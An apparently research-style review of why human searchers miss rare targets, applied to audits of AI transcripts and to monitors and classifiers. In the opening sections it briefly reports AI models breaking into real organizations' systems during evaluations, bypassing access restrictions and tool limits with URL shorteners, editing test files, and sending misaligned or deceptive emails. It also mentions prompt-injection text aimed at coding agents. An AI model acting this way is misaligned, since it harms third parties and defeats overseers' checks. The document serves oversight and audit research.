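# Missing rare targets in screening tasks and what it implies for misbehavior audits

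## Reviewing AI conversations as a search for rare cases

In a misbehavior audit, people review AI conversations, or the step-by-step records that AI agents leave as they work, to find misbehavior or estimate how often it occurs. Nearly everything they read is harmless. A team may read a thousand transcripts, find one doubtful case or none, and then have to decide whether there was almost nothing to find or whether its readers missed something.

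Research on other kinds of screening suggests that people reviewing AI conversations will miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a weapon, a tumor or, in an audit, a conversation in which an AI misbehaved. In a 2005 laboratory search that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues modeled on baggage X-rays, people missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and about 30% when only 1% of trials contained one. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. All of these people were looking at images, so applying the result to people who read transcripts is an inference.

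Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models, while working on hacking exercises, could have reached the open internet. The search found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed such signs. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. AI did most of the searching. Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of that many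 transcripts, so they have to infer from it what the rest contain.

### How an audit proceeds

Before anyone reads the conversations, the team has to write down what counts as misbehavior, which can take very different forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A reader will probably notice the server commands but is much more likely to miss a shortened web address in a long browsing log.

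The team also has to choose what unit to count. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring AI agents, counts single actions, so an agent's edit to a test file is a target but the harmless actions around it in the same run are not. The choice of unit can determine whether a behavior looks rare. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), where AI agents did business with one another by email, a classifier marked 12.58% of 2,583 emails as misaligned. Yet 17 of the 20 runs contained at least one such email, even when the researchers excluded false factual claims, the most common type.

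The team then draws a sample of transcripts. If the sample is random, its rate of misbehavior is an estimate of the rate in everything the model produced. But at two minutes each, reading 100,000 conversations would take one person more than 3,300 hours, mostly spent on recipes, spreadsheets and bug fixes. Many teams therefore screen the transcripts first with an automated classifier, often a second language model with written instructions (a "judge" or "monitor"), and send people mainly the ones it flags.

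Reviewers label each transcript according to the written definition, and the team then calculates the rate of misbehavior. If the sample was random, the rate is the number of transcripts labeled as misbehavior divided by the number read. If the team picked more from some groups than from others, it has to weight each group's results by the group's share of all the transcripts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) is a small example. To check each AI judge, the researchers gave a person ten cases: four that the judge had marked positive, three it had marked negative and three borderline ones. They then weighted each group by its size in the full set of audits.

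An audit can miss a target in several ways. The team may not sample it, as happened with Anthropic's fourth incident, the classifier may discard it, or a reviewer may read it and judge it harmless. A larger sample and a better classifier reduce the first two kinds of miss but not the third, which the low-prevalence effect would make more common.

### Four outcomes, and an example in numbers

Each time a reviewer labels a conversation, one of four things happens.

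| | Reviewer reports misbehavior | Reviewer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation contains misbehavior** | Hit | Miss |
| **Conversation contains none** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of targets that the reviewer finds, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer overlooks. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free conversations that the reviewer wrongly reports. These three rates describe the reviewer, while prevalence, the share of conversations that contain a target, describes the material. People who build classifiers call the hit rate "recall" and also use "precision", the share of reported conversations that contain a target. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier, because the same false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms per hit when targets are scarce.

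Suppose a company holds 100,000 conversations and 100 of them contain misbehavior, a prevalence of 0.1%. This figure is hypothetical but plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common severe problem it measured in Claude conversations occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The figure is also close to the incidence of breast cancer in Australia, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives as 0.115%. At this prevalence, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a reviewer, because someone who marked all 100,000 conversations as clean without reading any would be right 99.9% of the time.

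A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these conversations at random will encounter one target on average. Each of the 100 targets has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Reviewers can also miss targets that are in the sample. If we use miss rates from image search as an illustration and ignore false alarms, a reviewer who misses 7% of targets would report nothing in about 39% of such samples, and one who misses 30% would report nothing in about half.

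So a clean result from 1,000 conversations is weak evidence, no matter who reviewed them. If the true prevalence were 0.3%, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no cases about 5% of the time. Even a reviewer who misses nothing can therefore rule out only a prevalence above 0.3% with 95% confidence, and that limit is three times the real figure. Missing 30% of cases raises the limit to about 0.43%, so at this sample size chance in sampling adds more uncertainty than the reviewer's misses do.

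Reading more conversations reduces sampling error but doesn't lower the miss rate. A reviewer who read all 100,000 conversations would have no sampling error, but with a miss rate of 30% would find only 70 of the 100 targets and report a prevalence of 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

### What reviewers actually see

Experienced prevalence is the share of targets among the items a reviewer sees, including any that someone planted or selected. It can differ from the prevalence in the full stream by orders of magnitude, because most steps in an audit change the mix of targets and harmless items. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the company might use a classifier that flags 80 of the 100 targets and, by mistake, 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations. It might also teach new reviewers the definition of a target with a training set of 200 examples, half of them targets.

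| What the reviewer reads | Conversations | Targets | Experienced prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | about 1 | 0.1% |
| Queue of flagged transcripts | 1,079 | 80 | 7.4% |
| Everything the classifier did not flag | 98,921 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Training set | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The training set contains so many targets because it was assembled for teaching, and a learner who saw one target in a thousand examples would learn very little. Targets are also common in laboratory searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that the standard laboratory search has a target on half or all of the trials, while breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Even what experimenters call low prevalence can be high for an audit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues,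 2026) used 10% for its rare condition, a hundred times the rate in the example.

Target prevalence varies widely between flagged queues, and a single queue can contain many targets of one kind and few of another. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for hidden text that people had addressed to AI coding agents. Such text is not AI misbehavior, but the review process was similar. An automated stage kept 13,141 items, of which 17% were genuine findings. A further check for template text reduced these to 5,251, of which 43% were genuine, and people reviewed all of them. The reviewers therefore experienced a high prevalence of hidden text in general, but they confirmed 43 actual attacks, under 1% of the items they reviewed. The automated labels were also a poor guide to attacks. Of the 1,019 items labeled as attacks, 32 were among the 43 confirmed,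 and the other 11 confirmed attacks had a different label that only a human reader corrected.

If the low-prevalence effect carries over to transcripts, the same reviewer will have a different hit rate in each row of the table, and a good score on the training set will overstate how well that reviewer does on the random sample. The unflagged remainder should cause the most concern, because only about one in 5,000 conversations there contains a target, and it is the only place to find targets the classifier missed.

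### Why a person's "no" becomes the truth

To evaluate a classifier, a team needs an answer key, which people usually supply. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts reports of AI security incidents, calls its key a "gold set", the common term for records that a human has carefully labeled. The set holds 1,200 incidents, and the person labeling them recorded each judgment before seeing the classifier's. This blind labeling was meant to keep the classifier's mistakes out of the key, but it does not prevent the person's own mistakes.

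Auditors of AI conversations accept the human label because they have nothing better to check it against. By contrast, a baggage screener can open the bag, and a tumor that a radiologist overlooks may become apparent later. Whether an AI misbehaved in a given conversation often depends on judgment under a written definition, and there may be no later event that settles it. Outsiders may not notice even real damage. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's first report, the two that the company managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

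A positive label tends to get a second look, but a "no" ends the review. People also read few of the transcripts on which their "no" would matter most. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* set aside 300 turns in which its automated detector had found nothing, to learn what the detector had missed, but the author who checked the labels by hand covered only the first 29. In the running example, someone who read 300 unflagged conversations would meet 0.06 targets on average, so an attentive reader and one who had stopped paying attention would both probably answer "no" all 300 times.

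Reviewers' misses also distort the measured accuracy of the classifier. Suppose reviewers checked every unflagged conversation and found 14 of the 20 targets there. The company would count 94 targets, 80 of them flagged, and calculate a hit rate of 85% when the true figure is 80%. In the flagged queue, each real target that a reviewer misses is recorded as a false alarm, which makes the classifier's precision look worse than it is. OpenAI estimates in its documentation for GPT-5 that a monitor for deception has a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, and both estimates depend on the accuracy of the labels on the test conversations.

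Some researchers do question the human label. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, the person and one of the AI judges agreed on only seven of ten cases. The researchers put the disagreement down to human error, because the person had treated certain file edits as too minor to count, while the written definition covered any editing, creating or deleting of files while answering a question. They had a reason to recheck these cases because the judge had answered "yes" and the person "no". When both answer "no" to a real target, the case goes into the answer key as harmless.

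## Models of why rare targets are missed

A searcher who answers "no" when a target is present may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something but judged the evidence too weak. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well a searcher can tell targets from other items and how willing the searcher is to say "yes".

### Two overlapping curves

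Suppose that every item gives the searcher some amount of evidence that it is a target. In a baggage X-ray, a dense L-shaped object gives a lot and a folded shirt gives very little. A plot of how often harmless items give each amount of evidence forms a bell curve, with a few items, such as hair dryers, at the high end. Targets form a second bell curve, centered on a higher amount of evidence. Where the curves overlap, the same amount of evidence could come from either kind of item.

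Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the peaks, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the searcher can only guess. When it is 4, they barely overlap. The searcher reports a target whenever the evidence passes a cut-off called the decision criterion, c, measured here from the midpoint between the peaks. Raising c produces more misses and fewer false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

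Researchers calculate both numbers from a searcher's answers. The formula for d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c is minus half the sum of the same two z values, where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had people look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 10% of the tools and gave false alarms on 0.70% of the other displays. When 2% contained one, they missed 31% and false alarms fell to 0.06%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. The close match in d′ is partly luck, because the second false-alarm rate is based on about six false alarms. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*,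 also describe it as a consistent finding that rarity mainly changes the criterion.

### The cut-off that makes the fewest errors

A searcher who raises the cut-off when targets are rare will make fewer mistakes overall. At the best cut-off, the expected cost of a wrong "yes" equals the expected cost of a wrong "no". Both depend on the prevalence, p, and on the relative height of the curves at that point. At a distance x above the midpoint, the target curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the other one. Setting the two expected costs equal and taking natural logarithms gives:

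c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and half the items are targets, the expression in square brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cut-off is at the midpoint. The table shows what happens as targets become rarer for a searcher with a d′ of 2.5.

| Prevalence | Best c | Targets missed | False-alarm rate | All errors | Errors from always answering "no" |
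|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 72% | 0.10% | 0.82% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 93% | 0.003% | 0.097% | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence, a searcher who kept the cut-off at the midpoint would miss 11% of targets and wrongly report 11% of other items, for a total error rate of 11%. Moving the cut-off to 1.84 would bring the total error rate just below the 1% that comes from always answering "no", but the searcher would then miss 72% of targets.

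In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 100 targets, a reviewer with this d′ who followed the rule would find six or seven targets and make about 97 mistakes. With the cut-off at the midpoint, the same reviewer would find 89 targets and wrongly report about 10,550 harmless conversations. These figures assume a d′ of 2.5 and that evidence in a transcript behaves like evidence in an image.

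Most people who commission an audit consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so they don't simply want the fewest errors. If they treat a miss as 99 times as bad, that weight cancels the 99-to-1 odds against a target at 1% prevalence, and the best c returns to zero and the miss rate to 11%. At 0.1% prevalence the weight has to be 999. If each false alarm takes a colleague two minutes to reread, the team would have to treat each miss as equivalent to losing about 33 hours of that colleague's time. That seems too low for a break-in at a real organization but too high for a shortened web address.

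Missing rare targets can be a sensible response to the wrong objective. A team that scores its reviewers on overall accuracy, or on how often they agree with colleagues who also nearly always answer "no", rewards them for setting a high cut-off for answering "yes".

Under this rule, searchers miss hard-to-spot targets most often. At 1% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, a searcher with a d′ of 4 would miss 20% of targets, and one with a d′ of 1.5 would miss 99%. If this carries over to transcripts, which is again an inference, a reviewer might keep catching obvious misbehavior but report almost none of the subtle kind.

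Searchers follow the rule only loosely. With a d′ of 3.7, the c that minimizes errors would be 0 when half the displays contain a tool and about 1.05 when 2% do. The people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment used stricter cut-offs than these in both conditions, although the experimenters had told them it was imperative not to miss a tool. The experimenters had also told them to keep the trials moving.

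The formula makes two assumptions that an audit may not meet. It assumes the curves are equally wide, but the curve for misbehavior is probably wider because misbehavior takes such different forms. It also assumes the searcher knows p, which a searcher has to learn from experience or from being told. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became stricter about rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without this feedback, people became more lenient instead, a shift called prevalence-induced concept change. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the low-prevalence effect, so the effect doesn't always require feedback.

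### Deciding when to stop looking

Signal detection theory in this form treats a whole display as a single piece of evidence and leaves out time, but a screener has to search a bag of many objects and decide when to stop looking. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared. Prevalence changed how long people took to answer "nothing here" but not how long they took to report a target. A single overall criterion could not explain this, so Wolfe and Van Wert proposed a model with two thresholds, now usually called the multiple-decision model.

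Godwin, Hout and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, describe the model as two repeated decisions. The searcher first decides whether the current object is the target, and ends the search with a "yes" if the evidence passes the criterion for a single item. Otherwise, the searcher decides whether to give up. The searcher keeps moving on to other objects until reaching the quitting threshold, then answers "nothing here". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each item and also give up sooner.

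Suppose a searcher inspects nine of the 12 items in each display and then gives up. If the target is equally likely to be any of the 12, the searcher never sees a quarter of the targets, however well they judge the items they inspect. If they also reject one in ten of the targets they inspect, their hit rate is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) found that people searching 24-item displays inspected about 13 items on average when 90% of displays held a target, but only about seven when 10% did.

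People may set the quitting threshold by trial and error. If each correct "nothing here" shortens the next search by one small step and each miss that the searcher learns about lengthens it by 12.5 steps, the threshold settles where the two changes balance. When half the displays contain a target, they balance at a miss rate of 8%. At 10% prevalence, they balance at 72%. At 5% prevalence, even missing every target would not offset the shortening, so searches would keep getting shorter. Real searchers do not drift this far, perhaps because they correct more strongly after missing something rare. It is unclear how the threshold would move for a reviewer who never learns whether a "no" was right.

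The original model assumes that searchers who find nothing always answer "no". Peltier and Becker argue that people sometimes guess instead. Suppose a searcher has inspected nine of 12 items without finding the target, and would have recognized it if it were among them. If 90% of displays contain a target, there is still a 69% chance that one is among the last three items, so "yes" is the better guess. At 50% prevalence the chance is 20%, and at 1% it is about 0.25%. Guessing can therefore explain why false alarms become common when targets are common. When targets are rare, a sensible guess would be "no", which is also the original model's answer.

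In a transcript, the items would be messages or actions, and giving up early would mean skimming or skipping the end of a long log. This is an inference from image searches, where people inspect items in a different order. They tend to look first at whatever resembles the target, so they may miss fewer than a quarter of the targets when they skip a quarter of the items. Someone who reads a transcript from top to bottom and stops early misses whatever the AI did last.

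### Habit, guidance and wandering minds

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many searchers notice the rare target but press the wrong key. After dozens of "no" answers in a row, the response has become a habit, and searchers press the key before they have finished judging the display. If so, people should answer unusually fast just before a miss, slow down just after it, and be able to correct themselves if they have a key for taking back the last answer, and Fleck and Mitroff's experiment found all three.

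This experiment also produced the textbook rise in c. Because c describes the pattern of a person's answers, it can rise when they respond too quickly out of habit as well as when they judge more strictly. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that habit explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Habit seems just as unlikely an explanation for someone who spends two minutes on each conversation, but a more plausible one for someone clicking through short exchanges.

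Rarity may also weaken guidance, the process by which features such as color steer attention toward likely targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people looking for several targets at once found each one faster and more reliably the more common it was, as if they had ranked the targets by importance. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how people rely on a color to direct their eyes when it often leads them to a target, and less when most objects of that color are harmless. In baggage, most objects in the suspicious colors are harmless. Weaker guidance would make people slower to reach rare targets and more likely to give up before reaching them.

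Misses on moving displays are hard to explain with a quitting threshold. Sonar operators and people watching surveillance video never answer "nothing here", so they have no separate searches to end early. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had people watch shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key only when they saw a target. The low prevalence effect was about as large as with still displays.

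One explanation is that a rapid first impression of the whole scene gives each item a level of "activation" based on how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target. People look closely only at items above an activation threshold. If rarity raises that threshold, they examine fewer items. In a still picture, they then run out of candidates and answer "nothing here" sooner, so this account predicts almost the same behavior as the quitting threshold. The predictions differ in tasks where the viewer doesn't decide when to stop searching.

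A stricter criterion for judging each item could also explain misses in moving displays. Becker and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole effect, because in an earlier eye-tracking study of rare targets, people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. But that study used still displays, and the later one did not track eye movements. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have stopped searching by looking away from the screen.

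Mind wandering would produce a different pattern of errors. Dewis and colleagues interrupted a search task to ask people whether they had been thinking about the task on the previous trial. When their minds had wandered, they missed more targets, gave more false alarms and took longer to answer that no target was present. The increase in both misses and false alarms means a lower d′, whereas a higher criterion would have reduced false alarms.

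Mind wandering probably doesn't explain all the misses, because it was associated with slower answers, while people in the same experiment answered "nothing here" faster when targets were rare. Despite the paper's title, the researchers conclude that rarity probably also has a direct effect. They did not control when people's minds wandered, so boredom or fatigue could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

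### Telling the explanations apart

These accounts call for different remedies. A key that undoes the last response would help a reviewer who pressed the wrong key in haste, but not one who stopped reading halfway. The accounts also predict different behavior as targets become rare.

| Explanation | Time before answering "nothing here" | False alarms | Did the searcher look at the missed target? |
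|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion for each item | Little change | Fewer | Yes |
| Lower quitting threshold | Shorter | Slightly fewer | Usually not |
| Habitual "no" | Shorter, especially before a miss | Fewer | Yes, and often realizes the mistake |
| Weaker guidance | Little change, but rare targets take longer to find | Little change | Usually not |
| Higher activation threshold | Shorter in still displays | Slightly fewer | Usually not |
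| Mind wandering | Longer | More | Sometimes, without taking it in |

Response times and false alarms distinguish mind wandering from the other explanations fairly well, and eye tracking helps tell those others apart. Donnelly and colleagues infer a failure of guidance when searchers look at the target late or not at all, and a failure of decision when they look straight at it and then hesitate or reject it. A quitting threshold that is too low also leaves targets unseen, so eye tracking alone cannot distinguish it from weak guidance.

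Experimenters can test whether people miss rare targets because they give up early by asking them to look for a rare target and a common one in the same set of displays. Someone who gives up early should miss both about equally often, because they do not know which target, if either, a display contains. Weak guidance toward the rare target, or a stricter criterion for reporting it, should mostly increase misses of the rare one. In one such experiment, Godwin and colleagues found that people often failed to look at the rare target and sometimes failed to recognize it when they did, so more than one of these explanations is probably right.

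Audit teams rarely have eye trackers, but their reading software could record how far down a transcript each reviewer scrolled and how long they stayed there. If a reviewer missed a case near the end of a long log, that record would at least show whether they reached it.

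## Laboratory experiments on visual search

In a laboratory, experimenters place every target themselves, so they can count every miss, which nobody can do exactly in an airport or a hospital. They can also make targets rarer without changing anything else about them.

Most later work on the subject starts from *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people arrays of objects somewhat like those in a baggage X-ray, asked whether each array contained a target, and told them after every answer whether they were right. People missed 7% of targets when half the arrays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. The miss rate had already more than doubled at 10% prevalence, which would be high for an audit.

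People tended to answer unusually fast just before a miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers makes searchers give up sooner and sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found a target. Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern but attributed it to a habit of pressing the "no" key too soon.

### Taking back a wrong answer

Fleck and Mitroff tested their explanation with 20 people, who each searched 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. Each display held 3, 6, 12 or 18 non-overlapping objects, gray and partly blurred, on a white background. Half the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing the Escape key during the next display.

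| Prevalence | Misses in the 2005 experiment | Misses without an Escape key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (2005) or 2% | 30% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

In the 2% condition, the ten people with the Escape key saw a total of 200 targets. They missed about 54 and used the key to correct about 34 of those misses. Nobody had told them they were wrong, so they must have noticed the mistakes themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors once people can correct them.

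Ten people are too few to support that conclusion. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections, proportionally not much less than the rise from 10% to 31% in the other group. The rise to 10% was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but a test on ten people can easily fail to detect a real increase of that size.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe then tested correctable search with realistic luggage images and still found the low-prevalence effect (*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, 2009). Peltier and Becker report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) that their earlier work also did not reproduce Fleck and Mitroff's result, and that Mitroff later published evidence of the effect. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues report in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*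 (2015) that the effect also persists in experiments that control for the habit of pressing the same key.

The difficulty of the displays probably explains part of the disagreement. People can easily recognize a hammer on a white background just after they answer, but they may never notice a knife under a laptop. Easy displays can even hide the effect of rarity. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy and produced few errors.

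Haste alone also does not seem to fully explain the misses. Wolfe's group found that people still missed many rare targets when penalties for fast answers slowed them down. Fleck and Mitroff replied that those people may have just waited before they began to search.

An audit team could add an undo key to its reading software with almost no effort, but any benefit for people reading transcripts is an inference.

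### The effect across 29 publications

Caruso and colleagues pooled the results of such experiments in July 2026. They looked for studies comparing low prevalence, which they defined as 1% to 30%, with medium prevalence of 40% to 60%, and obtained usable data on 62 comparisons from 29 publications. For each comparison they calculated Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

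For the decision criterion, g was −1.80 (95% interval −2.14 to −1.46). It is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a difference this large means that the average person searching for rare targets demanded more evidence than about 96% of people searching for common ones. The size of the shift varied a lot between experiments, and the researchers expect a new study to find a g anywhere from −3.50 to −0.10.

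For d′, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which shows no reliable change, but the way d′ was calculated may hide a small loss. The formula gives no finite value when someone makes no false alarms, so Caruso and colleagues followed a common convention and replaced the zero with half an error. In blocks like Fleck and Mitroff's, half an error is 0.5% of the 100 target-free displays at high prevalence but 0.05% of the 980 at low prevalence. A person who never gives a false alarm would therefore appear to gain 0.7 in d′ and 0.35 in c when targets become rare, even if their hit rate stayed the same.

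The shift was 0.97 larger on the same scale in experiments where people were told after every answer whether they were right, although the interval around that figure (0.08 to 1.86) only just excludes zero. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a searcher who is repeatedly told that "nothing here" was correct learns how rare targets are and becomes more reluctant to report one. The experiments mentioned earlier, in which people became stricter only with feedback, included searches for road hazards and cancerous blood cells. Feedback at the end of each block made no clear difference, but all six results on this came from one publication.

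Reviewers in an audit rarely learn whether a "no" was right, so the average laboratory result may overstate how far their criterion shifts. They may still learn in other ways that targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but announced before each set of displays whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. A reviewer who has heard that the last audit found two cases in 5,000 conversations has similar information.

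The −1.80 may be too high. The smaller and less precise studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when striking results are more likely to be published, and Caruso and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed work. They also found roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, but fewer than half had enough data to use. However, they sometimes had to treat two sets of scores from the same people as if they came from different people, which makes an effect look smaller than it is.

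Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, far above the 0.1% in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence. Extending that line to an audit would be a mistake, because the line depends on the gap in percentage points. Prevalences of 2% and 0.1% are 48 and 49.9 points below 50%, so the line predicts almost the same shift for both. The rule that minimizes errors depends on the odds instead. For a searcher with a d′ of 2.5, the miss rate under that rule rises from 62% at 2% prevalence to 93% at 0.1%.

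### Targets people never looked at

With eye tracking, experimenters can tell whether searchers looked at the targets they missed. Peltier and Becker (2016) call a miss a selection error if the searcher never looked at the target, and an identification error if the searcher looked at it but did not recognize it.

When targets are rare, searchers more often fail to look at them and more often fail to recognize the ones they do look at. Donnelly and colleagues report that searchers look at fewer objects in each display as prevalence falls, which leaves more targets unseen. Most misses in the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier were targets that searchers never looked at. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (Hout, Walenchok and colleagues, 2015) found that people took longer to look at rare targets and sometimes failed to recognize one they were looking straight at.

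Godwin and colleagues found mainly identification errors. Sixteen people searched for a T of a particular color among L shapes. The displays alternated between a kind that contained a T 95% of the time and a kind that contained one 5% of the time, and the experimenters made sure people knew which was coming. People looked at the T equally soon in both kinds of display, but in the 5% displays they were less likely to report it after looking at it.

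These results may differ because of how easily the target draws the eye. Godwin and colleagues told people the color of the T, so they could go straight to the few letters that matched. If every letter is black, color doesn't help, and someone who gives up early will leave many letters unchecked. Misbehavior in a transcript seldom stands out, so a reviewer who stops early would probably make selection errors, though this is again an inference from experiments with images.

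People expect a rare target less and have also seen it less often, and the same experiment separated these two factors. In one condition, the T had the same color in both kinds of display, so people saw it constantly but still expected it only in every other display. In the other condition, the rare T had its own color. People failed to recognize rare targets more often in both conditions, but the effect was about twice as large when the rare T had its own color. Expectation therefore matters even for a familiar target, and lack of practice with the target makes people fail to recognize it more often still.

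Reviewers who often find one kind of misbehavior in an audit could keep expecting to find something, but they would get no practice with the other kinds. If the result carries over to transcripts, they would still miss a larger share of an unfamiliar kind than of the one they see every day.

Eye tracking is limited because people can look at something without taking it in. An identification error may mean that the searcher considered the target and rejected it, or that they weren't paying attention.

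### How much mind wandering explains

Misses in simple searches are surprisingly random. Wolfe and Choi, in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5% to 10% of the Ts. Missing a T once tends not to change the chance of missing it when the same display is shown again. Which targets people miss may therefore depend on their state of mind rather than on the display.

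In June 2026, Dewis and colleagues tested 60 people, who searched online for a colored T among Ls. Half the displays contained a T for 33 of the participants, and only 10% did for the other 27. After a quarter of the 1,420 displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Participants received no feedback. The researchers compared six statistical models of the results. For misses, the best-scoring model included mind wandering and left out prevalence, and the researchers concluded that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect.

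The comparison of models is weaker evidence than it seems. On one of the two scoring methods, the winning model's lead over the three closest alternatives was within the margin of error, and all three give prevalence some role. The design also favored models without prevalence, because each person saw only one prevalence and the models gave each person a separate baseline for accuracy. Those baselines can absorb a difference between the two groups. The winning model did not link prevalence to mind wandering, so it cannot explain why people missed rare targets more often.

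In the model that allowed for every influence, by contrast, low prevalence still increased misses after Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering. Low prevalence also increased mind wandering, but only modestly. A rough calculation from their estimates suggests that the extra mind wandering explains at most about a quarter of the increase in misses.

Even the link between rarity and mind wandering is uncertain. People in the 10% group reported more mind wandering after displays that contained a T, but there was no clear difference after displays without one. If long stretches without a T cause mind wandering, the difference should appear on both kinds of display, because participants don't know which kind is coming. Perhaps finding or missing the T affected what people reported. Someone who has just found a T will probably say they were paying attention, and the 10% group found a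 smaller share of the Ts they were shown.

Response times also count against the claim because mind wandering slowed "nothing here" answers, while rarity sped them up. The estimated effect of rarity was about five times as large as that of mind wandering, so something else, such as giving up early, must have sped people up by more than mind wandering slowed them down.

The pattern of errors in other studies also suggests that mind wandering is not the main cause of missed rare targets. Mind wandering lowered d′ in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, but Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons and found no reliable drop in d′ when targets were rare.

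In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task in which 10% of trials contained a target, then a set of other tests. Students who took longer to answer that no target was present tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Accuracy correlated only weakly, at 0.29, with how well they sustained attention in a separate 15-minute task. That task did not measure mind wandering directly, but search time was clearly the better predictor of who would find the rare targets.

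Mind wandering may still matter more in practice than in this experiment. Dewis and colleagues point out that their frequent questions probably pulled people's attention back to the task, and that a T is easy to notice even when one is thinking about something else. A reviewer reading their fortieth conversation about spreadsheets has no such interruptions and has to follow what the AI is doing. These experiments didn't test that kind of reading, so we can only guess how much mind wandering would affect an audit.

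### Prevalence below 1%

By changing only how often targets appear, experimenters can show that rarity itself causes people to miss a larger share of them. A comparison between two real workplaces could not show this, because the staff, equipment and targets would all differ.

The design works poorly, however, when targets are as rare as they are in many audits, because it needs too many displays. To estimate a miss rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points, an experimenter needs about 80 targets. At 0.1% prevalence, that means 80,000 displays, or about 67 hours of searching at three seconds each. Experimenters could divide the work among 80 people, but each would then see about one target.

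Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches in a mobile game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

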